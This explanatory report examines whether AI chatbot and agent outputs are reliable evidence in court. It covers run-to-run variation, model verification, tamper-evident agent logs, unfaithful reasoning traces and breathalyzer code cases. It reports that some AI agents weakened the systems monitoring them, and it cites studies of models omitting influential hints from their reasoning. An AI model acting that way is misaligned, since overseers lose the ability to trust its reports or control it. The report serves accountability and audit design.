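Whether an agent words its reports the same way each time doesn't show whether they are correct. It could repeat the same error in every report because it always misses the same thing, or it could word every report differently and still be right each time.

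### Three sums from one chatbot

The judge in the New York trust case ran his own small test of Copilot, the Microsoft chatbot that the expert had used to check his figures. The beneficiary complained that his aunt, the trustee, had kept a house in the Bahamas instead of selling it and investing the money. The expert had estimated what the money would have earned in a Vanguard index fund.

In *Matter of Weber*, Schopf (2024) describes asking Copilot what $250,000 invested in that fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth on January 31, 2021. On one court computer, Copilot returned $949,070.97, which did not match the expert's figure. It returned $948,209.63 on a second computer and a little more than $951,000 on a third. The highest and lowest answers differ by only about 0.3%, but Schopf wrote that "the fact there are variations at all" called Copilot's reliability into question.

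The variation in Copilot's answers was a reasonable warning sign, but the main problem was that even answers matching to the cent would not have shown the court whether the figure was correct. The question has one right answer, which anyone could calculate from the fund's published returns. At most one of Copilot's three answers was right, and all three could have been wrong by far more than the differences between them.

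Schopf had already found that the beneficiary failed to prove any breach of duty by his aunt, and that the expert's calculations started more than three years too early, so the outcome did not depend on Copilot. He still held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, and that it should go through a *Frye* hearing on whether the relevant field accepts the method.

Law professor Eric Goldman thinks a special rule for AI was unnecessary. His *Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report* compares the chatbot to a spreadsheet, which an expert would probably have to hand over so that the other side could check the assumptions and the numbers. The comparison is good, but handing over a prompt and a total achieves less, because only the spreadsheet contains the whole calculation.

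### Why the same prompt gives different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every possible token. The software normally picks among the high-scoring tokens partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the software always picks the highest-scoring token, so the same prompt should produce the same answer every time.

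In practice, running the same model on the same input often doesn't reproduce the output, because computers round numbers as they add them, and the order of addition affects the rounding. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, gives an extreme example in which a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0 but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1.

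Servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and they add numbers in whatever order is fastest for a batch of that size. The model's scores for possible next tokens can therefore shift slightly depending on how many other people are using the service. Such a small shift changes which token is chosen only when two tokens are nearly tied, but every later token then builds on the new choice.

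These shifts can also occur without batching. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) found that answers varied on a chip handling a single request. At the 280th step, a change in one score from 24.625 to 24.5 swapped the top two tokens.

Other changes probably matter more in litigation, where years can pass between an analysis and a trial. A provider may update a model without changing its name, or retire it. An agent that searches the web or queries a live database will find different material a month later.

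The same model can also behave differently depending on which company runs it. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites tests of vendors offering the Kimi K2 model, in which some vendors matched a reference version only 61% to 72% on a rough measure of tool use. It also describes a fault at Anthropic that went undetected for weeks and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts. If an expert had used the service during those weeks, a rerun after the repair would probably have given a different and better answer.

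### A thousand runs at temperature zero

To measure the effect of batching, Thinking Machines Lab gave an open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens and differed from the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight as New York City.

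Queens is part of New York City, so both versions of Feynman's birthplace are correct. A court that required identical output would still treat the difference as a failure.

The researchers then changed the software so that it added each request's numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. All 1,000 answers came out identical. The fix slowed the system. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 with the first version of the fix and 42 with an improved version.

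Later work has reduced the cost:

- The developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running models, built on the fix in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), they cut the extra time from about 62% to about 34%.
- The slowdown can still spread to other users. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, measured a server handling 11 requests at 931 tokens a second. When one request needed repeatable output, the speed for all 11 fell to 415. Their alternative generates text the fast way, rechecks it in a fixed order and redoes any part that differs, but only for requests that need it, such as audits.
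- *CoRun* (2026) and *BlockLock* pad the work to a fixed shape instead of rewriting the underlying calculations. Qi and colleagues report that one version of their method adds less than 1% to the time that ordinary batching takes.

*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* calls exact repetition a "tractable engineering problem", and these results support that view as long as nothing else changes. Qi and colleagues guarantee identical output only with the same hardware, software versions and batch size. The *Batch Invariance* manual page for vLLM, another popular program, still describes the program's repeatable mode as a beta feature. Anyone can download the models it lists as tested. A company that rents a model over the internet cannot switch on such a mode itself, because the provider controls the servers.

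Small differences can have larger effects on an agent, because one changed token may lead it to open a different file. Qi and colleagues tested 188 requests that required a tool, and in two of them the model's instruction to the tool changed with the batch. If an agent used tools 100 times per run and each instruction had an independent 1% chance of changing, about 63% of runs would include at least one change.

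Exact repetition would help the prosecution test a report, though it would not make the report more accurate. Their accountant could change one ledger entry, run the agent again and know that any difference in the report came from that entry. If the agent's output varied between identical runs, the accountant would need many runs to distinguish the effect of the entry from chance.

### When varied answers are acceptable

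Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, has argued that variation can even be informative. In *United States v. Deleon* (2024), a robber had pointed a gun at a cashier, and the trial court increased his sentence for having "physically restrained" a victim. Precedent required the appeals court to agree, but two of its judges wrote separately to say that the precedent was wrong. Rosenbaum (2024) interpreted the phrase using dictionary definitions of its two words, while Newsom asked chatbots about the whole phrase.

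When Newsom put the same question to Claude twice, he got slightly different answers, which he said "rocked me back on my heels a little bit". He then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini ten times each, in a new chat each time. The 30 answers differed in length and in their examples, but he found a "common core" in the idea that restraint involves bodily contact or some device or other object. He reasoned that people asked on the street would also word their answers differently, and that whatever their answers had in common would be the phrase's ordinary meaning.

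This makes sense for a question about how people use words, because usage varies. It would not justify the sums in *Weber*, since the investment had only one value on a given day. Newsom was also researching a point of law, so no party had to prove to him that the chatbots were reliable.

Even for ordinary meaning, 30 similar answers show only that the models are consistent. Checking whether those answers match how people speak would take something like the street survey Newsom imagined. He called his experiment "not perfectly scientific" and wanted chatbots to supplement dictionaries, not replace them.

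### Twenty runs on the same ledgers

For the ledger report, a stable conclusion matters more than stable wording. Suppose that the prosecution's accountant runs the company's agent 20 times on the same ledgers, and 17 of the reports find no fraud. That is 85%, but 20 runs is a small sample. The simplest formula for a 95% confidence interval is:

0.85 ± 1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 20)

This gives a range of 69% to 101%, but a rate can't exceed 100%. The Wilson interval, a formula that works better for small samples, gives about 64% to 95%. If the accountant ran the agent 200 times and 170 reports found no fraud, the range would narrow to about 79% to 89%.

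These figures describe how the agent behaves on these ledgers. They do not mean there is an 85% chance the company is innocent, since an agent that answered "no fraud" whatever books it received would score 20 out of 20.

To learn how strongly 17 no-fraud reports out of 20 suggest that the books are clean, the accountant would need to test the agent on books with known answers. Suppose she runs it 20 times on each of 100 other sets of books, 50 clean and 50 with planted frauds, and at least 17 of the 20 reports find no fraud for 45 of the clean sets and 15 of the fraudulent ones. A result of 17 or more is then three times as likely from clean books as from fraudulent books (90% ÷ 30%). This is a likelihood ratio of 3, the same kind of measure as in the DNA cases, and it is weak evidence that the books are clean.

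The three reports that found fraud deserve more attention than the 17-to-3 count. If one of them identifies an invoice to a customer that allegedly does not exist, the accountant can check whether the customer exists. If the invoice is fake, the 17 favorable reports cannot outweigh it.

The court also needs to know how many times the company ran the agent before choosing a report. Even if only 15% of runs found no fraud, a company that ran the agent 20 times would have about a 96% chance of getting at least one favorable report to show the jury.

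Software that guarantees identical output would not help with this test, because 20 identical runs are no more informative than one. The accountant would have to vary something that should not matter, such as the order of the ledgers or the wording of the instructions, and see whether the conclusion changed.

Running a different model is usually a better test than rerunning the same one, since a different model may not make the same mistakes. Schopf's three computers all used Copilot, so he only had reruns of the same system. But developers train language models on much of the same text, so two models can share a mistake. And when two systems disagree, as the DNA programs did, the disagreement does not show which one is wrong. An accountant who worked through the ledgers without seeing any of the AI reports would be more independent than another model.

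### Proving which model ran

Sometimes the parties dispute whether a particular model produced the report. A provider can save money by running a smaller or compressed model instead of the one it advertises, without telling users.

Karvonen and colleagues check for this by running the finished text through a trusted copy of the model. They use the same random seed, the number that fixes the software's random choices, and compare each token with the one the copy would have picked. Over 98% of tokens match when the provider is honest. With 300 tokens, the method almost always detects a model that has been compressed to 4-bit numbers. It tolerates small rounding differences, so it works where an exact rerun would fail, but it requires access to a trusted copy.

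A zero-knowledge proof does not require that access. The provider commits to a model by publishing a fingerprint of it, then attaches to each answer a mathematical proof that this model produced the answer from the given input. The proof does not reveal the model. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that anyone can check such a proof in seconds or less, but that producing one is slow. Proving a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens took close to 15 minutes.

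Researchers are trying to make this cheaper, mostly by proving less:

- *IMMACULATE* (2026) covers only a sample of a provider's requests, on the reasoning that cheating pays only if the provider does it often.
- *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) makes the provider lock in the intermediate results of a calculation before it learns which parts it must prove. The method extends to models with 70 billion parameters.
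- *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) accepts a weaker guarantee in exchange for speed. It locks in a record of the calculation in 5.8 milliseconds, whereas an earlier system needed 388 seconds to prove a full run of a 7-billion-parameter model.

Customers can sample requests to check whether a provider routinely cheats. Sampling is less useful in court, where the dispute may concern one report that nobody sampled.

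None of these methods checks whether the answer is true. A perfect proof could certify that the advertised model wrote "no fraud occurred" about fraudulent accounts. The proof would be excellent evidence of the report's origin, but the authentication rules require very little evidence of origin.

### Results that anyone can check

People can check some answers without trusting whatever produced them. If a chatbot answers that 8,051 is 83 × 97, anyone can multiply the two numbers to confirm it.

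Machine-checked proofs do the same for much harder mathematics. A person or an AI writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program confirms that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The proof remains valid even if the AI would write a different one tomorrow, nobody can explain how the AI found it, or the provider has retired the model. Somebody still has to read the theorem, because the program does not check whether the formal statement means what its author claims.

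*Vosti* (2026) applies formal verification to the software that runs a language model. It shows that the output for one request does not depend on the other requests in the batch, if certain assumptions about the underlying code hold.

Most courtroom questions have no formula for checking the answer. Whether an accounting entry is fraudulent depends partly on what somebody knew and intended, which can't be calculated from a ledger. The ledger may also omit or misstate transactions. Two competent accountants could reason carefully from the same incomplete records and disagree.

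Parts of an AI report are still easy to check, including its arithmetic, whether an invoice exists and whether a cited article is real. A finding of fraud is usually easier to check than a finding of no fraud, because it points to particular entries.

Experts can also ask AI for work in a form that others can check. The expert in *Weber* could have asked Copilot to build a spreadsheet from the fund's published returns instead of asking it for a total. Copilot might have laid it out differently each time, but the aunt's lawyers could have checked the version he used cell by cell.

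## The record an AI agent would have to keep

Unlike the steps in a spreadsheet, an AI agent's steps are lost when it finishes unless something records them. The questions judges ask about reliability, including those in the note to draft Rule 707, imply most of what that record should contain, although American evidence rules do not list its contents.

| What a court may ask | What the agent's record would need | What the record leaves open |
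|---|---|---|
| **Origin:** which system produced this, and when? | Model and version, version of the agent software, time stamps, a hash of the finished report | Whether the report is right |
| **Inputs:** what did it work from? | Every document the agent read, with a hash of each | Whether the documents were genuine, and whether they were enough |
| **Method:** what did it do? | System instructions (the standing orders a model receives before any request), prompts, every tool call and its result, every human approval or correction | Why the model chose one step over another |
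| **Validation:** has anyone tested it? | Version and settings, for comparison with the tested system | The error rate |
| **Repeatability:** would it happen again? | Settings, copies of all inputs, including web pages and database results, and the logs of any other runs | How often the conclusion changes |
| **Opponent's access:** can the other side examine it? | A searchable copy, with a list of what somebody deleted, when and why | Access to the model itself |

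Small gaps in such a record can matter a lot. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a log that shows an agent queried a database but omits the query and the data that came back. The paper also proves that a missing field can make it impossible to determine from a log whether a rule was followed. If a company requires an accountant to approve every entry its agent sets aside, but the log has no field for approvals, nobody can tell from the log whether the company followed that rule, no matter how long the log is.

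The logs of discarded runs belong in the record too, because an accurate log of the one run the company liked could still mislead the jury.

### Chaining the entries

Anyone with access to an ordinary log file can edit it. A tamper-evident log makes later edits detectable:

1. A recorder writes an entry for each thing the agent does.
2. It hashes the entry together with the previous entry's hash and stores the result. Each hash therefore depends on everything before it.
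3. At intervals, the recorder signs the latest hash with a secret key, which shows who vouched for it.
4. It sends the signed hash to an outsider, who notes the time and returns a receipt.

Real hashes are too long to follow by eye, so this example uses a toy version. It multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the number in the new entry and keeps the last three digits as the new fingerprint.

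| Entry | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Opened the December ledger: 912 entries | 0 × 7 + 912 = 912 | 912 |
| 2. Searched for late-night sales: found 14 | 912 × 7 + 14 = 6,398 | 398 |
| 3. Set sales aside as routine: 11 | 398 × 7 + 11 = 2,797 | 797 |

The company lodges the final fingerprint, 797, with an outsider that night. The log shows three late-night sales that the agent did not set aside, and before trial somebody changes the 14 in entry 2 to 11 to hide them. Entry 2 now produces 395, which does not match the stored 398. A careful forger would also recalculate the rest of the chain. That would make the log consistent again, but its final fingerprint would be 776, which does not match the 797 that the outsider holds.

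A forger could get past this toy example by also changing the 11 in entry 3 to 32, which brings the final fingerprint back to 797. Nobody knows a practical way to do that with SHA-256.

The chain can't reveal anything that never reached the recorder. Suppose the agent searched for late-night sales with a tool that nobody had connected to the log. The log would contain only the first and third entries, the company would lodge 395, and every later check would pass.

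Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested these protections by tampering with a 10,000-entry log at ten positions. The hash chain alone caught nine of the ten edits, missing the edit to the last entry because no later hash depended on it. It caught none of the forks, in which someone produces a second, internally consistent version of the log. Comparing the log with hashes stored externally caught all ten forks.

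The fork result matters most in a lawsuit, because a company that controls its own log can recalculate the whole chain. It can also rewrite anything recorded since it last lodged a hash, so it needs to lodge hashes often.

Bindschaedler and colleagues record their hashes on a public blockchain, at an estimated $2.30 per 100,000 entries on a cheap network, because the two sides may not have agreed beforehand on a third party they both trust. A court needs this less, since it can hear evidence from a commercial time-stamping service and decide whether to believe it.

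### What recording costs

Logging adds too little delay to justify keeping no log. The full version of Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder took about 48 millionths of a second and used 512 bytes per entry. At that rate, an overnight run of 10,000 steps would need about half a second of extra computing and 5 megabytes of storage, though copies of the documents the agent read could take far more space. Most of their tests used synthetic workloads, but the recorder added even less time when they replayed 38 events from real coding agents.

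Other systems have produced similar results. *AuditWeave* (2026) recorded about 44,600 events a second on one processor core. That was 93 times slower than adding items to an unprotected list, but the delay is still trivial compared with the time a language model takes to respond. Nian and colleagues report a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for a system that also checks each tool call against a policy before allowing it. Their system blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

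How the recorder organizes the log affects whether an opponent can use it. In one of Bindschaedler and colleagues' simulated incidents, a text search of an ordinary log for the safety check on a destructive command returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant. A search of labeled fields returned only the relevant entry. The researchers planted the incident and wrote the queries themselves, so a real investigation would probably be messier, but a prosecutor's accountant searching thousands of entries would have the same problem.

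Keeping good logs is much better than trying to reconstruct events afterwards. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides statistical signals in the text that agents write, so that an investigator without logs can work out which of several agents wrote each part. The method attributed about 82% to 87% of the text correctly in its main tests, but it can't restore a missing record of a search or show whether somebody altered the surviving records.

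*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the record back to the model's fine-tuning and deployment. That history would help a court find out what changed between the version someone tested and the version used in the case. The paper leaves open how auditors would use such records and whether keeping them changes anyone's behavior.

### Standards, mostly in draft

In June 2026, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published a standard for registering signed statements with an outside party, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues). A company sends a signed statement to a "transparency service", which adds it to a permanent ledger and returns a receipt. If the content is sensitive, the company can send only its hash.

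The standard was written for software supply chains, but its format suits other records. It describes two limits that would matter in court: registering a statement proves only who made it, and a company can register some statements and withhold the rest.

Proposals for the agent's log itself are much less settled. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and the following drafts have no official standing:

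- Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, would require each entry to identify the agent and its software version, the time, the action and its outcome, and whether the recorder wrote the entry before or after the action. The language model's name, human overrides and outside time stamps are optional.
- Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026), in *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, define a format for the messages exchanged in an agent's session, which is closer to what an expert's opponent would ask for.
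- Hood (2026), in *AGTP-LOG*, aims to stop an audited party from forging its own trail. But the log covers the creation, changes of status and revocation of agents' identities, so it would not show which ledgers an agent had opened.

The optional fields in Sharif's draft are among those a court would need most. The draft also favors hashes of inputs and outputs over the text itself, to protect privacy. A hash of a prompt lets someone confirm that a copy matches the original, but if nobody kept a copy, the opposing party can't find out what the company asked.

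International and European standards bodies are also writing logging standards, partly to support the EU's AI Act. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft by June 2026, while its European counterpart was at an earlier stage. VDE, a German engineering association, explains that the European draft uses risk management to identify which events to log. A system designed that way might not log an event that posed no safety risk but later mattered in a lawsuit.

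### What the log would settle about the ledger report

With a complete log, the prosecution's accountant could confirm which agent wrote the report, which ledgers it read and whether those files match the company's originals. She could see whether the finance manager had told the agent halfway through to ignore transfers between subsidiaries. She could also compare the agent's version and instructions with those in any validation study.

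With the log, the accountant could explain some of the agent's choices exactly. If the agent wrote a small program that skipped every sale under $10,000, that program is the reason those sales are missing from its analysis, and the accountant can rerun it. But if the model read an entry and judged it routine, the log may contain only the explanation the model gave.

The log can't replace a validation study or an expert's judgment about whether the ledgers were sufficient and the work supports the report's conclusion.

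An expert reading the log also has to separate what it shows from what they infer. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (2026) examines attempts to trace, from saved logs, where an agent got a piece of information, such as the account number for a transfer. An investigator may guess the right source even when the log doesn't show it, and agreement between several readers does not replace the missing evidence. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for investigating AI agents, grades evidence for this reason. A claim that one event caused another needs a higher grade of evidence than a claim that both occurred, and blaming a named party needs a higher grade still.

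### Why the model's explanation is weak evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text can leave out things that influenced the answer. In a 2025 experiment described in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Anthropic researchers added hints, such as a suggested answer, to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint influenced the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so a detailed explanation can still be incomplete.

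Young ran a similar test on 12 models that anyone can download. The rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. The models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers, which is a good reason to keep the reasoning as well as the answer. The exact rates are uncertain. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same responses gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

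Omissions are a particular worry when an agent is supposed to work from documents. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined models that did not always follow their source documents. On one set of sources, Claude argued in about 65% of its reasoning that the source was misinformation, then gave an answer that departed from it. An accountant reading that reasoning could spot the departure. GPT-4o's most common failure was harder to catch, because the reasoning covered the document's structure but never mentioned that the answer departed from it.

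Even when the reasoning is relevant, a reader may not be able to tell which parts mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured how each step affected the answer by restarting models 50 times from each of several points in their reasoning. In one geometry problem, two steps looked similar because the model considered in both whether it had made a mistake, but the first made no difference, while the second raised the chance of reaching the model's final answer from about 52% to 94%. AI judges that read only the text identified the important steps better than a simple baseline did, but fell well short of what was possible. The study tested fairly small models on mathematics.

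Some models' answers do depend on the reasoning they write. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), removing a step from the reasoning of OpenAI's o4-mini changed its answer 74% to 88% of the time on five of six tasks. For most of the general-purpose models in the study, the steps made little difference to the answer. Even a model that relies on every step it writes can leave out something else that influenced its answer.

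A better way to test an explanation is to change the supposed cause and run the model again. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a system that does this automatically. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 model misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 responses. When the system renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in one of 30. Three tools that read a model's internal activity did not help another AI predict the results of such experiments.

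The same approach would work on the ledger agent. If it set aside a sale because the customer was "well established", the prosecution's accountant could substitute an unknown customer and see whether the agent still set the sale aside. She could set up the test from the logged prompts and documents.

Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the agent's reasoning out of their log because its form varies between models, it may contain private or proprietary material, and a provider's contract may forbid keeping it. These are real obstacles, but a company expecting a dispute should keep the reasoning where it can. If the agent recorded doubts about an invoice, the other side could investigate them, though a lack of recorded doubts would be poor evidence that the invoice was sound.

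### Who writes the log, and who may read it

A log that an agent writes about its own actions is self-reported. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened the systems meant to monitor them. The recorder should therefore be separate software that the agent can't change, ideally placed between the agent and its tools so that every action must pass through it.

That protects the log from the agent but not from the company, which may control both. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), another IETF draft, proposes that the user, the agent and each outside service keep separate records linked by shared identifiers. If the company stored its ledgers with an online accounting service, that service's access records could show that the agent opened a file missing from the company's log. This is one of the few practical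 checks on omissions, but it does not help when the company runs every system itself.

A full log may also expose private information, such as employees' salaries or customers' bank details. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026) warns that chat logs can contain medical and financial information that people typed believing it was confidential.

Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each entry's content with a separate key, so a company could open three entries for an auditor and keep the others closed. The auditor would still see the number, time and tool name of every entry, and could ask a judge to open more. But anyone who obtained the key for a whole batch, for example through a subpoena, could read everything in it. Sharif's draft lets a company delete an entry's content and leave a marker in its place, which keeps the chain intact and makes the deletion visible.

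*HANSARD* proposes keeping hashes for years and disclosing content only under legal process. It notes that the six-month minimum in European law for keeping some AI logs is short compared with the length of lawsuits. Hashes take little storage, but they can only confirm content that someone has saved separately, so a company that expects litigation needs to preserve the content as well.

### Logs as business records

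A party that wants to use an agent's log at trial may have to deal with the hearsay rule. For company records, parties usually rely on the business records exception, Rule 803(6), which covers records that a business keeps routinely and makes at about the time of the events they describe.

Records made for a lawsuit have long tended to fail this test. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), a railroad offered a statement that its engineer, who had since died, had given after a crossing accident. The Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of the statement because such statements were mainly useful "in litigating, not in railroading".

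The company may not need the exception for most of the log, because courts do not treat automatic software entries as a person's statements. A prompt such as "search these ledgers for fraud" is an instruction and contains no assertion. But if the finance manager typed "I checked these three sales and they are genuine", the company would normally need an exception to use that note to prove that the sales were genuine.

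The purpose of the log would matter much more if lawmakers adopted Jeffrey Bellin's proposal to treat AI statements as hearsay. A company that records every agent it runs, for its own bookkeeping and security, could argue that the log is routine, but a log its lawyers switched on for one job looks more like the engineer's statement. The ledger report could fall between the two if an always-on recorder captured an unusual job done for a trial. A judge might reasonably admit the entries showing which files the agent opened and exclude the agent's explanations of why the sales were innocent.

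Prosecutors could more easily use the log against the company, because the hearsay rule generally does not exclude a party's own statements, or those its employees make as part of their jobs, when the opposing party offers them. A court might therefore let prosecutors use the finance manager's note even if it would not let the company do so.

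## Whether court rulings have changed how systems are built

A recorder is of no use in court unless somebody has built it into the agent. Developers are seldom parties to the cases in which people dispute their software's output, so a ruling usually reaches them only through their customers. Several things have to happen in turn:

| Step | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| A judge excludes the output, or orders someone to disclose how the software produced it | Somebody objects, can pay for experts, and persuades the judge that the problem is more than a matter of weight |
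| The user loses something | The output mattered and the user had no good substitute |
| The user asks the vendor for a change | The user knows what was missing and has leverage, such as a contract term or a rival supplier |
| The vendor changes the product | The change costs less than losing the customers who need it |
| The user installs the new version | The new version doesn't create a bigger problem for the user |

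Court rulings should have a good chance of changing how breath-alcohol testers are built. A reading over the legal limit can be enough to convict a driver, so a state has a lot to lose if its courts stop accepting the readings. States also buy these machines in bulk, which should give them leverage over the manufacturer. If court rulings have done little to change breath testers, they will probably do even less to change general-purpose AI.

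### New Jersey orders a fix

The New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (2008) concerned Draeger's Alcotest 7110, which measures each breath with infrared light and again with a fuel cell that reacts to alcohol. Two breaths give four readings, and if those are too far apart, the machine requires a third breath.

Twenty drivers challenged the device. A retired judge heard four months of testimony and found it reliable, subject to some changes. Draeger then joined the case, and the court sent it back so that defense experts could examine the source code. The new hearings brought out several facts about the software:

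- It had room for four readings, but a third breath produced six. The overflow altered one of them, and if that one was the lowest, the machine reported a higher result than it should have. Draeger's own expert found this fault.
- Somebody had switched off a feature that shut the machine down after a catastrophic error.
- The software sometimes raised the fuel cell's reading to allow for aging. The court thought this was scientifically sound, but neither of the independent experts who reviewed the code had noticed it. A Draeger programmer revealed it near the end of his testimony.

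A defense expert also claimed to have found thousands of programming errors. The court treated them as matters of style because nobody had shown that they affected a result.

The court was more troubled by a setting that had doubled the permitted difference between readings. In one of its examples, a driver's readings are 0.089, 0.080, 0.091 and 0.084, which average 0.086. The permitted range is then 0.081 to 0.091, so the 0.080 reading falls outside it and the machine should require a third breath. With the doubled range, the machine would have accepted the first two breaths.

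Prosecutors could still use existing results if they first checked them by hand on a worksheet the court supplied. For future tests, the court ordered the state to have Draeger correct the overflow and the range, switch error detection back on, and make the machine print its software version on every report. The state also had to recalibrate the machines every six months, build a database of results, and give each defendant 12 documents about the machine's testing and calibration.

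By the time of the ruling, Draeger had already switched error detection back on for other jurisdictions because of the case. Draeger also wrote a corrected version of the software for New Jersey, but the state asked permission not to install it because it would have made the new database unusable. In a September 2013 order in *State of New Jersey v. Jane H. Chun*, the New Jersey Supreme Court agreed that the state could keep the old software as long as people went on correcting its results by hand.

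The vendor changed the product, but the state didn't install the new version. The worksheets are probably part of the reason. They protected drivers from the known faults but also kept the old results admissible, so the state lost little by leaving the faults in the machine.

New Jersey later switched to a newer Draeger model, the Alcotest 9510, and no court there has decided whether it is reliable. The state's high court took up the question in May 2023 and paused many drunk-driving cases. According to New Jersey Courts' *Supreme Court Lifts Limited Stay of DWI Matters* (2025), most of the delay came from motions over who would pay for experts and transcripts. The court refused to make the state pay for the defense's experts, and the public defender's office found Colleen Cunningham, the driver challenging the device, ineligible for help. She withdrew her challenge, and the court dismissed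 the case in December 2025.

### Minnesota gets the code in hardback

Courts in most states that considered the question refused to give drivers a breath tester's source code. According to *Discovery of Breathalyzer Source Code in Dui Prosecutions*, a law journal article, judges reasoned that prosecutors could not hand over code that belonged to the manufacturer.

Minnesota was an exception because of its purchasing terms. Its request for bids required that copyrightable material arising from the contract belong to the state. *Minnesota Court Orders Release of Alcohol Breath Tester Source Code* (2007) warned that a ruling based on that clause might not set a broad precedent.

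Minnesota owned rights in the breathalyzer code but had no copy of it, and the manufacturer, CMI, called it a trade secret. The state sued CMI in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (*Minnesota, State of v. CMI of Kentucky, Inc*, 2009). MPR News' *Judge approves breathalyzer settlement* (2009) reports that CMI agreed to provide a printed, hardbound copy in Minnesota and to let people see the full electronic version at its headquarters in Kentucky. The code filled more than 1,100 pages, and the printed copy could not be run as a program.

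Judges granted requests for the code in more than 4,200 cases, but access helped few drivers. In the Minnesota Supreme Court's *In Re: Source Code Evidentiary Hearings* (2012), the company the defense had hired to analyze the code concluded that the machines gave valid measurements. The court upheld the numerical results. It also barred drivers from raising the same source-code arguments at their own trials, even to persuade a jury to give a result less weight. Three justices dissented.

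The drivers did win on one point. One version of the software could reject a good breath sample from people who blew very hard, because it required 1.8 liters of air from them instead of 1.1. The state can charge a driver who gives a "deficient sample" with refusing the test. The court upheld a ruling that prosecutors could not use a "deficient sample" report from that version without other evidence that the driver was at fault.

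CMI had a statewide contract, and state scientists had been discussing the problem with the company since 2006. The machines were still running that version at the time of a hearing in December 2010, so either CMI had not fixed the problem or the state had not installed a fix.

Minnesota did replace the machines. A schedule from the Minnesota Bureau of Criminal Apprehension (2011) shows that the bureau was preparing to buy 280 testers of a different make, the DataMaster, more than a year before the high court ruled. The litigation may have encouraged the switch, but the schedule does not include a reason for it.

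The new machines also had problems. During every test, each machine checks itself against a cylinder of gas with a known alcohol concentration. In 2025 the state learned that some police departments had installed cylinders incorrectly, a mistake that no review of the source code would have prevented. The Minnesota Bureau of Criminal Apprehension's *DataMaster updates* (2025) lists nine places with a total of 455 potentially affected cases. The bureau now lets only its own staff change the cylinders.

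### Massachusetts and the 432 worksheets

In Massachusetts, the state police laboratory that certified the breath-test machines had to change much more than the machines did. The state also used the Alcotest 9510, which about 600 drivers challenged together. In February 2017 a judge found that the device and its source code could produce reliable results, according to the presentation *MA Breath Test Litigation, OAT, and Steps Forward* (Bernard, O'Sullivan and Rall, 2023). But until September 2014 the laboratory had no written procedure for calibrating the device. Staff passed the method along by "word of mouth around the lab", so the judge presumed that results from machines certified before then were unreliable.

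That ruling is a rare example of a court excluding a machine's results largely because a record was missing. It did not cause the laboratory to write a procedure, since the laboratory had already done so, although breath-test litigation in the state had begun in 2013.

The second, more serious problem was that the judge had ordered the laboratory to hand over all its certification worksheets, and it intentionally withheld 432 that recorded failures. Of the 1,976 it produced, only 11 showed a failed calibration. According to the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court in *Commonwealth vs. Lindsey A. Hallinan* (2023), the supervising scientist considered the withheld worksheets irrelevant because no machine went into use until it had passed. They came to light in August 2017, through testimony in another case and a public records request.

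In January 2019 the judge extended the exclusion until the laboratory filed an application for national accreditation that was likely to succeed, adopted proper rules for disclosing evidence, trained its staff, and posted key documents on a public website. The laboratory had met all these conditions by April 18, 2019.

*Hallinan* then extended the consequences to about 27,000 people who had pleaded guilty or been convicted. They could ask to withdraw their pleas or get new trials without proving misconduct in their own cases, and prosecutors could not use the old breath results again. The state lost the use of those results because its laboratory had hidden evidence, although WBUR (2023) reported that most of the tests had no calibration problem.

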